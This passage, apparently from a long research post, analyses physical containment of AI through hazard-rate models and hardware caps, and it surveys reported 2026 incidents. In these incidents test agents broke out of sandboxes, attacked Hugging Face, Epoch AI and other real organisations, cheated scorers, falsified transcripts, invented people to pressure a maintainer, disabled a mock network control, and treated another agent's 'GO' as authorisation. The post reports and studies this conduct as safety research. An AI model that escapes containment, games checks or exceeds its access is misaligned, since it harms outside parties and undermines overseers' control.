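Another LessWrong reader, who had skimmed the paper, objected that the main safety measure people such as Yudkowsky call for is to pause or halt AI development. The climbing example fits that proposal poorly, since a pause is more like persuading the climber to stay at four feet or come down than helping her get higher.

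Cappelen and colleagues suggest that anyone who takes their conclusion seriously might consider banning certain kinds of AI research or restricting hardware. A hardware restriction is itself a physical constraint, so their argument doesn't count against every kind of containment. It can support a cap on the chips available for training, which can hold down capability, while opposing strong confinement of a model that keeps getting more capable. But the cap would have to tighten as training methods improved, or capability would keep rising while people believed the cap had stopped it.

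## What an imperfect constraint adds up to over many years

A supporter and an opponent of physical containment could agree that a barrier has a 1% chance of failing catastrophically this year and still disagree about how much good it will do. The opponent may expect people to need the barrier for thousands of years, over which a 1% yearly risk would make failure almost certain. The supporter may expect the yearly risk to fall, or people to find something better within a few decades.

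### Adding up the risk

The hazard rate is the chance that a safeguard fails catastrophically in a given year, if it has not failed before. A catastrophe here means one that people can't recover from, so they have to avoid it every single year. If *hₜ* is the hazard in year *t*, the chance of surviving *n* years is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

$$S(n) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

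For example, if the hazard is 10% in the first year and 20% in the second, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

Some papers use a continuous version, which adds up the hazard over time to get a cumulative hazard *H*. The chance of survival is then *e*⁻ᴴ. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that the hazard rate here is not a probability, although the two nearly match over a short period. A cumulative hazard of 0.01 means a 1% chance of catastrophe, but one of 1.39 means a 75% chance, not 139%.

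The extinction hazard comes from every dangerous system in the world, not just those in one building. If 100 sites each have an independent 0.01% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 1% a year. Nobody has measured these rates, so the hazards in the examples below are illustrative.

### A hazard that stays the same or rises

Suppose the risk of human extinction is 1% every year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 0.004%. A constraint that halves the annual risk raises these chances to about 61% and 0.7%.

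Halving a constant hazard doubles the average time before a catastrophe, in this case from 100 years to 200. That greatly benefits people alive today and their grandchildren, but the chance of surviving forever remains zero. A 90% chance of lasting a thousand years requires a hazard of about 0.01% a year, so the constraint would have to remove about 99% of the original risk.

Halving the extinction hazard helps less if the hazard rises over time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which advanced AI speeds up economic growth and nobody reduces the risk. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by a fixed amount each year when consumption grows exponentially. In another, it rises towards a limit, so in the long run it is nearly constant.

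If a hazard starts near zero and rises by a fixed amount each year, halving it gives people about 41% more time before they reach the same total risk. If the hazard instead grows by 10% a year, halving it gives them at most about seven more years.

### A hazard that falls

Now suppose the hazard starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%. The chance of surviving in the long run is about 90%. If a constraint halves the hazard every year, that chance rises to about 95%. Even a temporary constraint helps a good deal here, because about 65% of the total hazard comes in the first ten years. Halving the hazard for those ten years alone would raise long-run survival to about 93%.

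*Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a convenient approximation for cases where each year's risk is a fraction *b* of the previous year's. The total risk over an infinite future is about the same as the risk over 1/(1 − *b*) years at the starting level. If *b* is 0.9, that is ten years, so with a starting risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%.

The paper also shows that something has a chance of surviving indefinitely if it gains just one extra copy per unit of time. The equivalent for containment would be adding one independent barrier every year. If each barrier had a 10% chance of failing in any year, the chance of all of them failing in the same year would be 10% in the first year, 1% in the second, 0.1% in the third and so on, and the chance of surviving forever would be about 89%. But real barriers share weaknesses, so the yearly risk would stop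 falling once it reached the chance of one cause making them all fail.

A floor like that makes a big difference over long periods. Suppose the hazard falls by a tenth each year but never below 0.1%. The chance of survival is still about 84% over a century, but only about 34% over a thousand years.

| Yearly hazard | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 100 years, hazard halved | After 1,000 years, hazard halved |
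|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Starts at 1%, rises by a tenth each year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth each year to a floor of 0.1% | 84% | 34% | 92% | 59% |

In the last row, halving applies to the floor as well as to the starting hazard.

### Finding a lasting solution first

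A constraint may only have to hold until people find a lasting solution, such as a reliable way to give AI systems safe goals, or a ban that governments can enforce everywhere. Suppose such a solution arrives at a constant rate *a* and a catastrophe arrives at a constant rate *h*. In any short period, the chances of the two events are in the ratio *a* to *h*, so the chance that the solution comes first is

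$$\frac{a}{a+h}$$

If both rates are 5% a year, people have a 50% chance of reaching the solution first. A constraint that halves *h* to 2.5% raises this to 67%. Doubling the rate at which people reach the solution would have the same effect.

A constraint that halved both rates would leave the chance at 50% and double the average wait from 10 years to 20. An air gap might do this by making the system inside much harder for researchers to study. So a constraint improves the odds only if it reduces the danger proportionally more than it slows the search for a solution.

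Halving *h* raises the chance of success most when the two rates are similar, and never by more than about 17 percentage points. If *a* is 50% and *h* is 5%, halving *h* raises the chance from 91% to 95%. If *a* is only 0.1% and *h* is still 5%, the chance rises from 2% to 4%. If no lasting solution exists, *a* is zero and the constraint only postpones the catastrophe.

If *a* is 5%, people have an 83% chance of reaching the solution first even with a constant 1% hazard, although their chance of lasting a thousand years at that hazard is 0.004%. A supporter thinking about the next few decades and an opponent thinking about the next few millennia can therefore agree about the barrier and the yearly risk but still reach opposite conclusions.

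### What a year of delay is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses almost the same model as two other papers from autumn 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and *Agreements Have a Clock*. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model is right, but it makes the value of delay easier to calculate.

The model divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard comes from running systems at a given level of capability, so it builds up for as long as people stay at that level. Step hazard comes from moving to a higher level. Slower development adds state hazard because people spend more time at each level, but it also gives safety researchers more time to reduce both kinds. Which effect is larger depends on the hazards and on how productive the research is.

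In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, with step hazard and state hazard contributing equally. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. During a pause, step hazard stops. State hazard continues but falls as researchers learn more.

Suppose developers pause for a year before any of the danger begins. The remaining cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to about 0.5, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 39%, plus any risk during the pause itself. The pause would be worthwhile unless the chance of catastrophe during that year were more than about 59%.

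This result depends almost entirely on how much safety research is assumed to reduce later hazards, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats as unknown. If a year of research cut later hazards by only a tenth, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%, and a pause that carried more than a 13% risk of its own would do more harm than good.

Physical constraints could help with both kinds of hazard. A cap on hardware can slow the move to higher capability, while an air gap can make existing systems less dangerous to run.

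Delay also has downsides that a hazard rate leaves out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He finds that it is often in the interests of people who already exist to accept even a high probability of catastrophe. In many of his models, the best course is to move quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Someone who gave much weight to future generations would probably want a longer pause.

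### Oversight for thousands of years

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, make the most detailed argument that small risks will eventually add up to disaster. They describe four ways humanity could survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
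- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

They treat these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. They are concerned with survival over a few thousand years, and their estimates count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive.

Physical constraints appear in two of the layers. An off switch is part of oversight, and a restriction on chips could be part of a cultural plateau. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a careful ban on powerful chips could allow relatively safe research to continue.

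#### Why they expect oversight to fail

They expect many AI systems to operate in different places under different fallible safeguards, so the risks will be partly independent and will accumulate. The risk will also tend to grow as AI systems become more powerful. People would therefore need almost perfect safeguards to survive for thousands of years.

This argument assumes that the hazard stays constant or rises. If so, the conclusion follows from the arithmetic. For a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, the hazard would have to average about 0.0035% a year, or roughly 1 in 28,000.

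Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also consider whether the hazard might fall because people use AI to improve safety, but they reply that danger will still sometimes get ahead of safety. Suppose there is no danger in most years, but every 50 years a new capability brings a 10% chance of destruction. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then about 12%.

The reply works only if these dangerous periods continue and don't become much milder. If each one were a tenth less dangerous than the last, people would have about a 36% chance of surviving all of them, however many there were. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think developers will keep creating new dangers. Even if developers controlled a system perfectly, they might be able to give up a little control for a lot more power, and they would eventually be tempted to.

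The argument leaves out the possibility that oversight protects people until they find a lasting solution. Each layer's estimated chance of working assumes that the previous layers have failed, so the estimate for oversight assumes that alignment and a ban have already failed. If an off switch gave researchers enough time to solve alignment, this method would count that as a success for alignment. The argument is a good reason not to rely on oversight alone for thousands of years, but a much weaker objection to relying on it for 20 years while people work on a lasting solution.

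#### Their estimates of doom

To estimate the probability of destruction, they multiply the chances that each layer fails. They do this for several imaginary people with different opinions:

| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
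| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These numbers come from combining opinions, not from measurement. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reject the strong optimist's view and think the risk is at least 5%. For someone who gives each of the four layers a 5% to 25% chance of working, they put the probability of doom at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since 0.75⁴ is about 32%.

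Because the estimates cover such a long period, they imply less danger in the near future than they seem to. The pessimist gives oversight only a 10% chance of working over 3,000 years. If the risk of failure is constant, that works out to about 0.08% a year, or about 7% over the first century. If a better off switch halved the yearly risk, oversight's chance of working would rise to about 32%, and the pessimist's overall probability of destruction would fall from 66% to 50%. So even a pessimist who accepts the whole framework has reason to want imperfect constraints, as long as they don't make the other layers less likely to work.

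In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the method can also leave out ways to survive, so it gives only an upper bound on the risk. For example, many powerful AI systems might prevent one another from taking over, even if people controlled none of them. Listing ways humanity could be destroyed has the opposite weakness and gives a lower bound, so Dung recommends using both methods.

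In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their figure is an upper bound in principle, but doubt that it is much too high. They are happy to add a fifth layer for worlds with many powerful AI systems. If that layer had a 20% chance of working when the others failed, it would cut every estimate in the table by a fifth, so the alignment fan's 21.6% would become 17.3%.

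### How a fixed cap on hardware erodes

The hazard behind a barrier can rise even if the barrier doesn't change. A cap on hardware is the clearest example. Effective compute grows even under a fixed cap, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times. Under a fixed cap, effective compute would grow 243-fold (3⁵) in five years at three times a year, and 7,776-fold at six times a year. To keep effective compute constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap by three every year in the first case and by six in the second.

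The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute over five years | Yearly cut needed to stand still | Cap after five years of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32-fold | One half | 3 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 243-fold | Two thirds | 4 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 7,776-fold | Five sixths | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 10 times | 100,000-fold | Nine tenths | 10²⁰ |

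An owner who started with 1,000 chips could keep only about four after five years if efficiency tripled every year, and less than one if it grew sixfold every year.

#### How certain the rate is

The last row may be too pessimistic. It comes from a check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that compared older models with newer ones that matched them using less training compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The check had few models to compare, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

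*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that how fast training efficiency improves depends on how much computation developers use. It cites an estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. But for models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the ten-year gain could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. A lower cap might therefore erode more slowly. However, 10¹⁶ operations is far below any cap that people are likely to adopt, since a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would finish such a training run in ten seconds.

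The same paper finds that much of the progress came in large jumps. At 2023 levels of computation, replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind current language models, accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A regulator who cut the cap by two thirds every year might therefore be too strict for several years and then suddenly far too lenient.

Future progress could also be faster or slower than these estimates suggest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI could automate much of the research and speed it up. But the estimates come from a period when developers had more computation every year. A strict cap might slow progress by leaving researchers with fewer chips to test new methods on.

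A cap on spending would erode faster than a cap on operations, because the computation a dollar can buy grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. With efficiency tripling each year, effective compute under a spending cap would grow about 3.9-fold a year, or roughly 900-fold in five years. Inspectors would also have to watch smaller and smaller collections of chips, unless they had monitored a large share of the world's hardware from the start.

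#### What a fixed cap still achieves

Even a cap that nobody tightens slows the growth of effective compute. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continued and efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year without a cap. It would take about two years to grow 243-fold, compared with five years under a fixed cap, where only efficiency improves. Three extra years could be valuable if people are likely to find a lasting solution soon, but they add very little over a thousand years.

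A cap also limits how many copies of a finished model can run. This matters because Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think AI could threaten humanity without being superintelligent, if millions of human-level systems controlled weapons and large parts of the economy. Each copy of a trillion-parameter model of the kind described earlier needs at least 13 chips, so an owner with 1,000 chips could run at most 76 copies. A million copies would need at least 13 million chips.

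Better methods will weaken this limit too. If the number of copies that fit on the same hardware tripled every year, 1,000 chips could run nearly 19,000 copies after five years. If it grew sixfold every year, they could run about 600,000. One copy can also handle many conversations at once, although those conversations share the speed of its chips.

Even after training, many current models give better answers when they can use more computation on each question, so an owner with few chips would have to choose between running more copies of a model and letting each copy use more.

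## How well isolation has held in tests and incidents

Nobody has measured how often physical barriers around an AI fail. The closest evidence comes from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached systems they weren't supposed to, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. In every case where the set-up is known, the agents' machines had a network connection, so these incidents are evidence about software isolation rather than air gaps.

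Testers usually turn off some of the safeguards found in the version of a model that customers use, to measure everything the model can do. This makes the isolation around the test more important, and it means the incidents may overstate how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

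The agents exploited flaws that the service's operators hadn't known about. This gave them a route to the internet and a place to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes. It was a common-cause failure, because two barriers failed through the same shared service.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

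In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The agents' activity crashed the service in early July, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't understand what was happening. The security team rebuilt the service, testing resumed, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July, after a security alert on 19 July.

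OpenAI already had monitors that scan a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

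Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, but over 90% of the 533 active on it during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. This suggests that keeping agents apart matters a good deal, although the agents that found the board often had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a real case of AI tampering with the record of its own actions. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that an air gap doesn't protect tests and monitoring from interference.

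The investigation has limits. It dealt mostly with the week of 7 to 13 July, it didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication.

A single air gap around both the sandboxes and the package service would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could still have taken over the service and exchanged messages, but they would have needed a person to carry something out of the building. Engineers would have had to load every software package from a disk, and that kind of inconvenience leads developers to choose software isolation instead.

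### A connection that nobody knew about

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs.

A misconfiguration had left the machines online, so the models reached the internet without defeating any barrier. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had noticed. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude mostly treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

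In the most serious incident, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, it broke into one company's application. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until late July. Anthropic managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

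Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This isn't the isolation's failure rate, because agents that solved their task inside the test environment, or gave up, never tested whether the connection was open.

The models also behaved differently once they had signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, continued its attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. In any event, a barrier counts as containment only if it holds regardless of what the model decides.

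The same fault seems to have affected other companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular attributed breaches by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue. The earlier example of 100 dangerous sites assumed that they fail independently, but several may fail together if they hire the same vendors and copy the same set-ups. For a given failure rate at each site, shared faults make it less likely that at least one site fails in a particular year, but more likely that many fail at once.

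An air gap is easier to check than a network setting. A technician can see that a machine has no network cable or wireless card, while a wrong setting can go unnoticed for months.

### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

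AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions beyond its task against real people or organisations. The Institute counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

These percentages are less informative than they look. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. The testers had also misconfigured some tasks, which made agents believe they couldn't succeed within the rules.

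In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the Institute has found no resulting harm. Its security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

The internet connection was deliberate, so no isolation failed here. But the runs show what an agent may do with a connection. An air gap would have blocked all 19 actions because they took place online.

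Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two testing organisations, including AISI, had found models trying to compromise outside systems in July. Some of those attempts succeeded.

### A second failure at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. Software again provided the isolation. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes OpenAI's admission that its case for the run's safety had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

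The first assumption was wrong because the network filter had a gap. The second held, but detecting the breach wasn't enough to stop the run promptly. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that a reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later, after the agent had sent at least 20 queries, including one about the capital of France. The queries seem harmless.

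Two hours could matter much more if an agent could access its own weights. In that time, it could copy out a one-terabyte model about nine times at 10 gigabits per second, but less than 0.1% of the model if the connection were capped at 1 megabit per second.

OpenAI had strengthened its isolation after July, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the upgrades were insufficient. Two failures within about ten weeks are too few to establish a rate, but they make it hard to argue that the first was a freak event, especially since the second happened while the company was paying unusual attention to the problem.

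### Cases reported in October

In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents attacked the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI hasn't verified this.

About 40 agents began probing the site on 20 October, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity by reading transcripts and warned Epoch the next morning.

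The two organisations then moved the tests to a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents realised it was a copy and reached the real one. They also got past further network restrictions. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents accessed no private data.

Trajectory Labs also ran agents without a network. In all three complete runs, the agents disabled a mock control on the blocked connection. This is the closest any of the 2026 cases comes to testing an air gap, but it is unclear whether the machines were physically disconnected, and three runs are very few.

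*AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier case, from May and June, that the research organisation Transluce found. Canada detected no breach. It is unclear whether or how the agents were isolated.

Other cases involve agents that had permission to use the web. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes an unreleased Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version wasn't available, the model submitted the real one.

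### How quickly people noticed

| Case | Isolation from the internet | First known breach or unsanctioned action | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Software | 26 May | Some staff in late May; security alert on 19 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | None, by mistake | April | Review of old records on 23 and 24 July |
| AISI's test runs | None, on purpose | 25 July | Traffic alert on 28 July |
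| OpenAI's training run | Software | 20 September | Reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes |
| Trajectory Labs' agents | Live website within reach at first | 20 October | Epoch during the attack; Trajectory Labs by the next morning |

Imperfect barriers can give people time to notice an escape, but this helps only if someone who understands the warning can stop the system. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff saw the first signs about six weeks before the attack, but the company didn't act on them effectively.

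The record also gives some support to the idea that people can learn from near misses without a disaster. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own incidents, and both companies then tightened their controls, though it is unclear whether the lesson will last.

The table leaves out breaches that nobody noticed or disclosed. Developers began looking much harder for them after July, so a rise in reports doesn't by itself mean that isolation was getting worse.

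### Whether an AI could copy itself elsewhere

An escape becomes much more serious if the system can self-replicate, meaning install itself on other computers and keep running there. AISI tests separate parts of this ability, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying out model weights, and keeping a copy running on a new machine.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the success rate of leading models on such tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests took place in controlled, simplified settings, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models have become considerably more capable since the report.

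Success rates on separate tasks can also be a misleading guide to how often a model would complete a whole sequence. Suppose self-replication takes four steps and a model has an independent 60% chance of completing each. It would complete all four 13% of the time. At 90% per step, it would complete them 66% of the time, so a moderate improvement on each step can make the whole sequence about five times as likely. Because every step is necessary, a physical constraint that blocks any one of them, such as copying out the weights, stops the sequence.

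Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself to an outside system in any of its three incidents. The agents at OpenAI went further into the company's infrastructure, but they were trying to pass a test rather than survive elsewhere. In separate experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### How easily an AI could persuade a gatekeeper

An air gap leaves people as the main route out, so its value depends on how well they resist persuasion. The earliest attempts to test this were Yudkowsky's role-plays, in which he played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. The gatekeeper did so in both trials he listed in 2002. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), he wrote that he had since played three more for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

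Yudkowsky's three wins in five are weak evidence. Even with randomly chosen gatekeepers, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and these gatekeepers had volunteered for an experiment about AI risk. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check whether his arguments would have worked on someone guarding a real AI.

The rules helped the person playing the AI by requiring the gatekeeper to keep talking, whereas a real gatekeeper could walk away or call a colleague. But the player was an ordinary human with a few hours, and a real AI could have much longer and might have read a great deal about its gatekeeper.

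*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) compared actual AI systems with debate champions and professional fundraising canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This is much better evidence than the role-plays because it used real AI systems and measured what people did with their money. It makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't be much better than trained humans at persuasion seem less likely to hold. However, they were writing about persuading people to act against their own interests, and donating to a cause doesn't clearly count. A gatekeeper who has been told never to connect the machine, and would lose their job for doing so, is harder to persuade than someone deciding whether to give away a few dollars.

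An AI may need to persuade only one gatekeeper, though. If ten employees can each connect the machine and the AI has an independent 5% chance of persuading each one, it has a 40% chance of persuading at least one. If the door to the network room needs two employees' keys, the AI has to persuade at least two, and its chance falls to about 9%. A lock can therefore make the gatekeepers more reliable as a group even if each is as easy to persuade as before. These figures are illustrative, and the AI might do better if the first employee helped it persuade the second.

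The maintainer in AISI's incident was in effect a gatekeeper, and did not give in to several invented people. The Institute considers this less reassuring than it sounds, because in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Replacing human gatekeepers with AI could create new problems. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated because it recognised it had no authority to run code on the company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI found that the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

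### Escapes from biology laboratories

Biologists have far more experience with physical containment than AI developers do. Pathogens sometimes escape from even their most secure laboratories, despite sealed rooms, filtered air, treated waste and strict procedures for staff.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2024) reviews published reports from those 22 years. It lists 309 people who caught infections in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 accidental escapes, or about one recorded escape every 16 months. Three of the escapes involved anthrax, three the SARS virus and three poliovirus. Many of the infections came from ordinary laboratories rather than high-containment ones. The true numbers are probably higher, because the review covers only published cases.

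The review can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many hours laboratories spent working with these pathogens. It does show that trained people working behind strong physical barriers still make mistakes. Equipment also wears out. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms.

The record of accidental virus leaks may understate the danger from an AI that plans, because a virus can't study its container, wait for a careless guard or offer anyone money. But a large AI model is much less likely than a virus to escape by accident. A virus can leave unnoticed on someone's sleeve and copy itself in any suitable host, while a large model takes up about a terabyte of storage and can run at normal speed only on suitable hardware.

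### The missing test of an air gap

No developer appears to have published a test in which a highly capable agent tried to escape a true air gap. The lack of recorded failures therefore doesn't show that air gaps work against such agents, because there may have been no escape attempts.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Microsoft had deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a system cut off from the internet. This shows that customers can use a language model behind an air gap. But answering analysts' questions doesn't test whether the air gap would contain a model that tried to escape, and GPT-4 was far weaker than the agents of 2026.

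Evidence from ordinary computer security is more discouraging. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. But its makers were skilled people working from outside, with resources that a contained AI wouldn't have.

In a useful test, persistent agents like those of July 2026 would work on difficult tasks on machines in a closed building, while staff carried data in and out under realistic pressure. Testers could record whether any unapproved data left, how long staff took to notice, and whether anyone agreed to connect the machines. They could also test a one-way link and a bandwidth cap separately, to see which barriers fail together. Such a test would cost little compared with training a leading model, but a good result would apply only to agents about as capable as those tested.

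## Whether a running AI system can be physically switched off

Staff can stop an AI that runs in one building by cutting its power or unplugging its network cable, but an AI that has copied itself to computers around the world is much harder and perhaps impossible to stop. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a local switch "probably technically trivial" and a worldwide one almost impossible. He thinks local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far.

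Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also divides serious incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. For the latter, he recommends investing in resilience immediately, so that an AI would have less to attack.

An incident can pass from the first group to the second quite suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI is running at *N* sites, that the number grows by a fraction *g* each day, and that authorities can close *k* sites a day. The number on the following day is

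$$N_{t+1} = (1+g)N_t - k$$

Suppose an AI system is running at *N* sites, the number of sites grows by a fraction *g* each day, and authorities can close *k* sites a day. The number of sites falls only if *N* is below *k/g*. If the number grows by a fifth each day and authorities can close 10 a day, the threshold is 50 sites. The authorities eventually close every site if they start when there are fewer than 50, but the number keeps growing if they start when there are more.

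An AI that started at one site would reach the tipping point of 50 sites in about three weeks if nobody intervened. If authorities could close 20 sites a day instead of 10, the tipping point would rise to 100, but the AI would get there less than four days after reaching 50. If a cap on outgoing bandwidth halved the rate of spread instead, the tipping point would also be 100, but the AI would take about seven weeks to reach it. In this example, halving the rate of spread gives people far more time than doubling the number of sites they can close each day.

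The example assumes that the authorities know where every copy is and that the AI keeps finding suitable hardware. The evidence that current systems could copy themselves like this comes from simplified tests.

### Why a model can run in so many places

Running a model takes much less computation than training it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and generating text takes about two. Training a trillion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁵.

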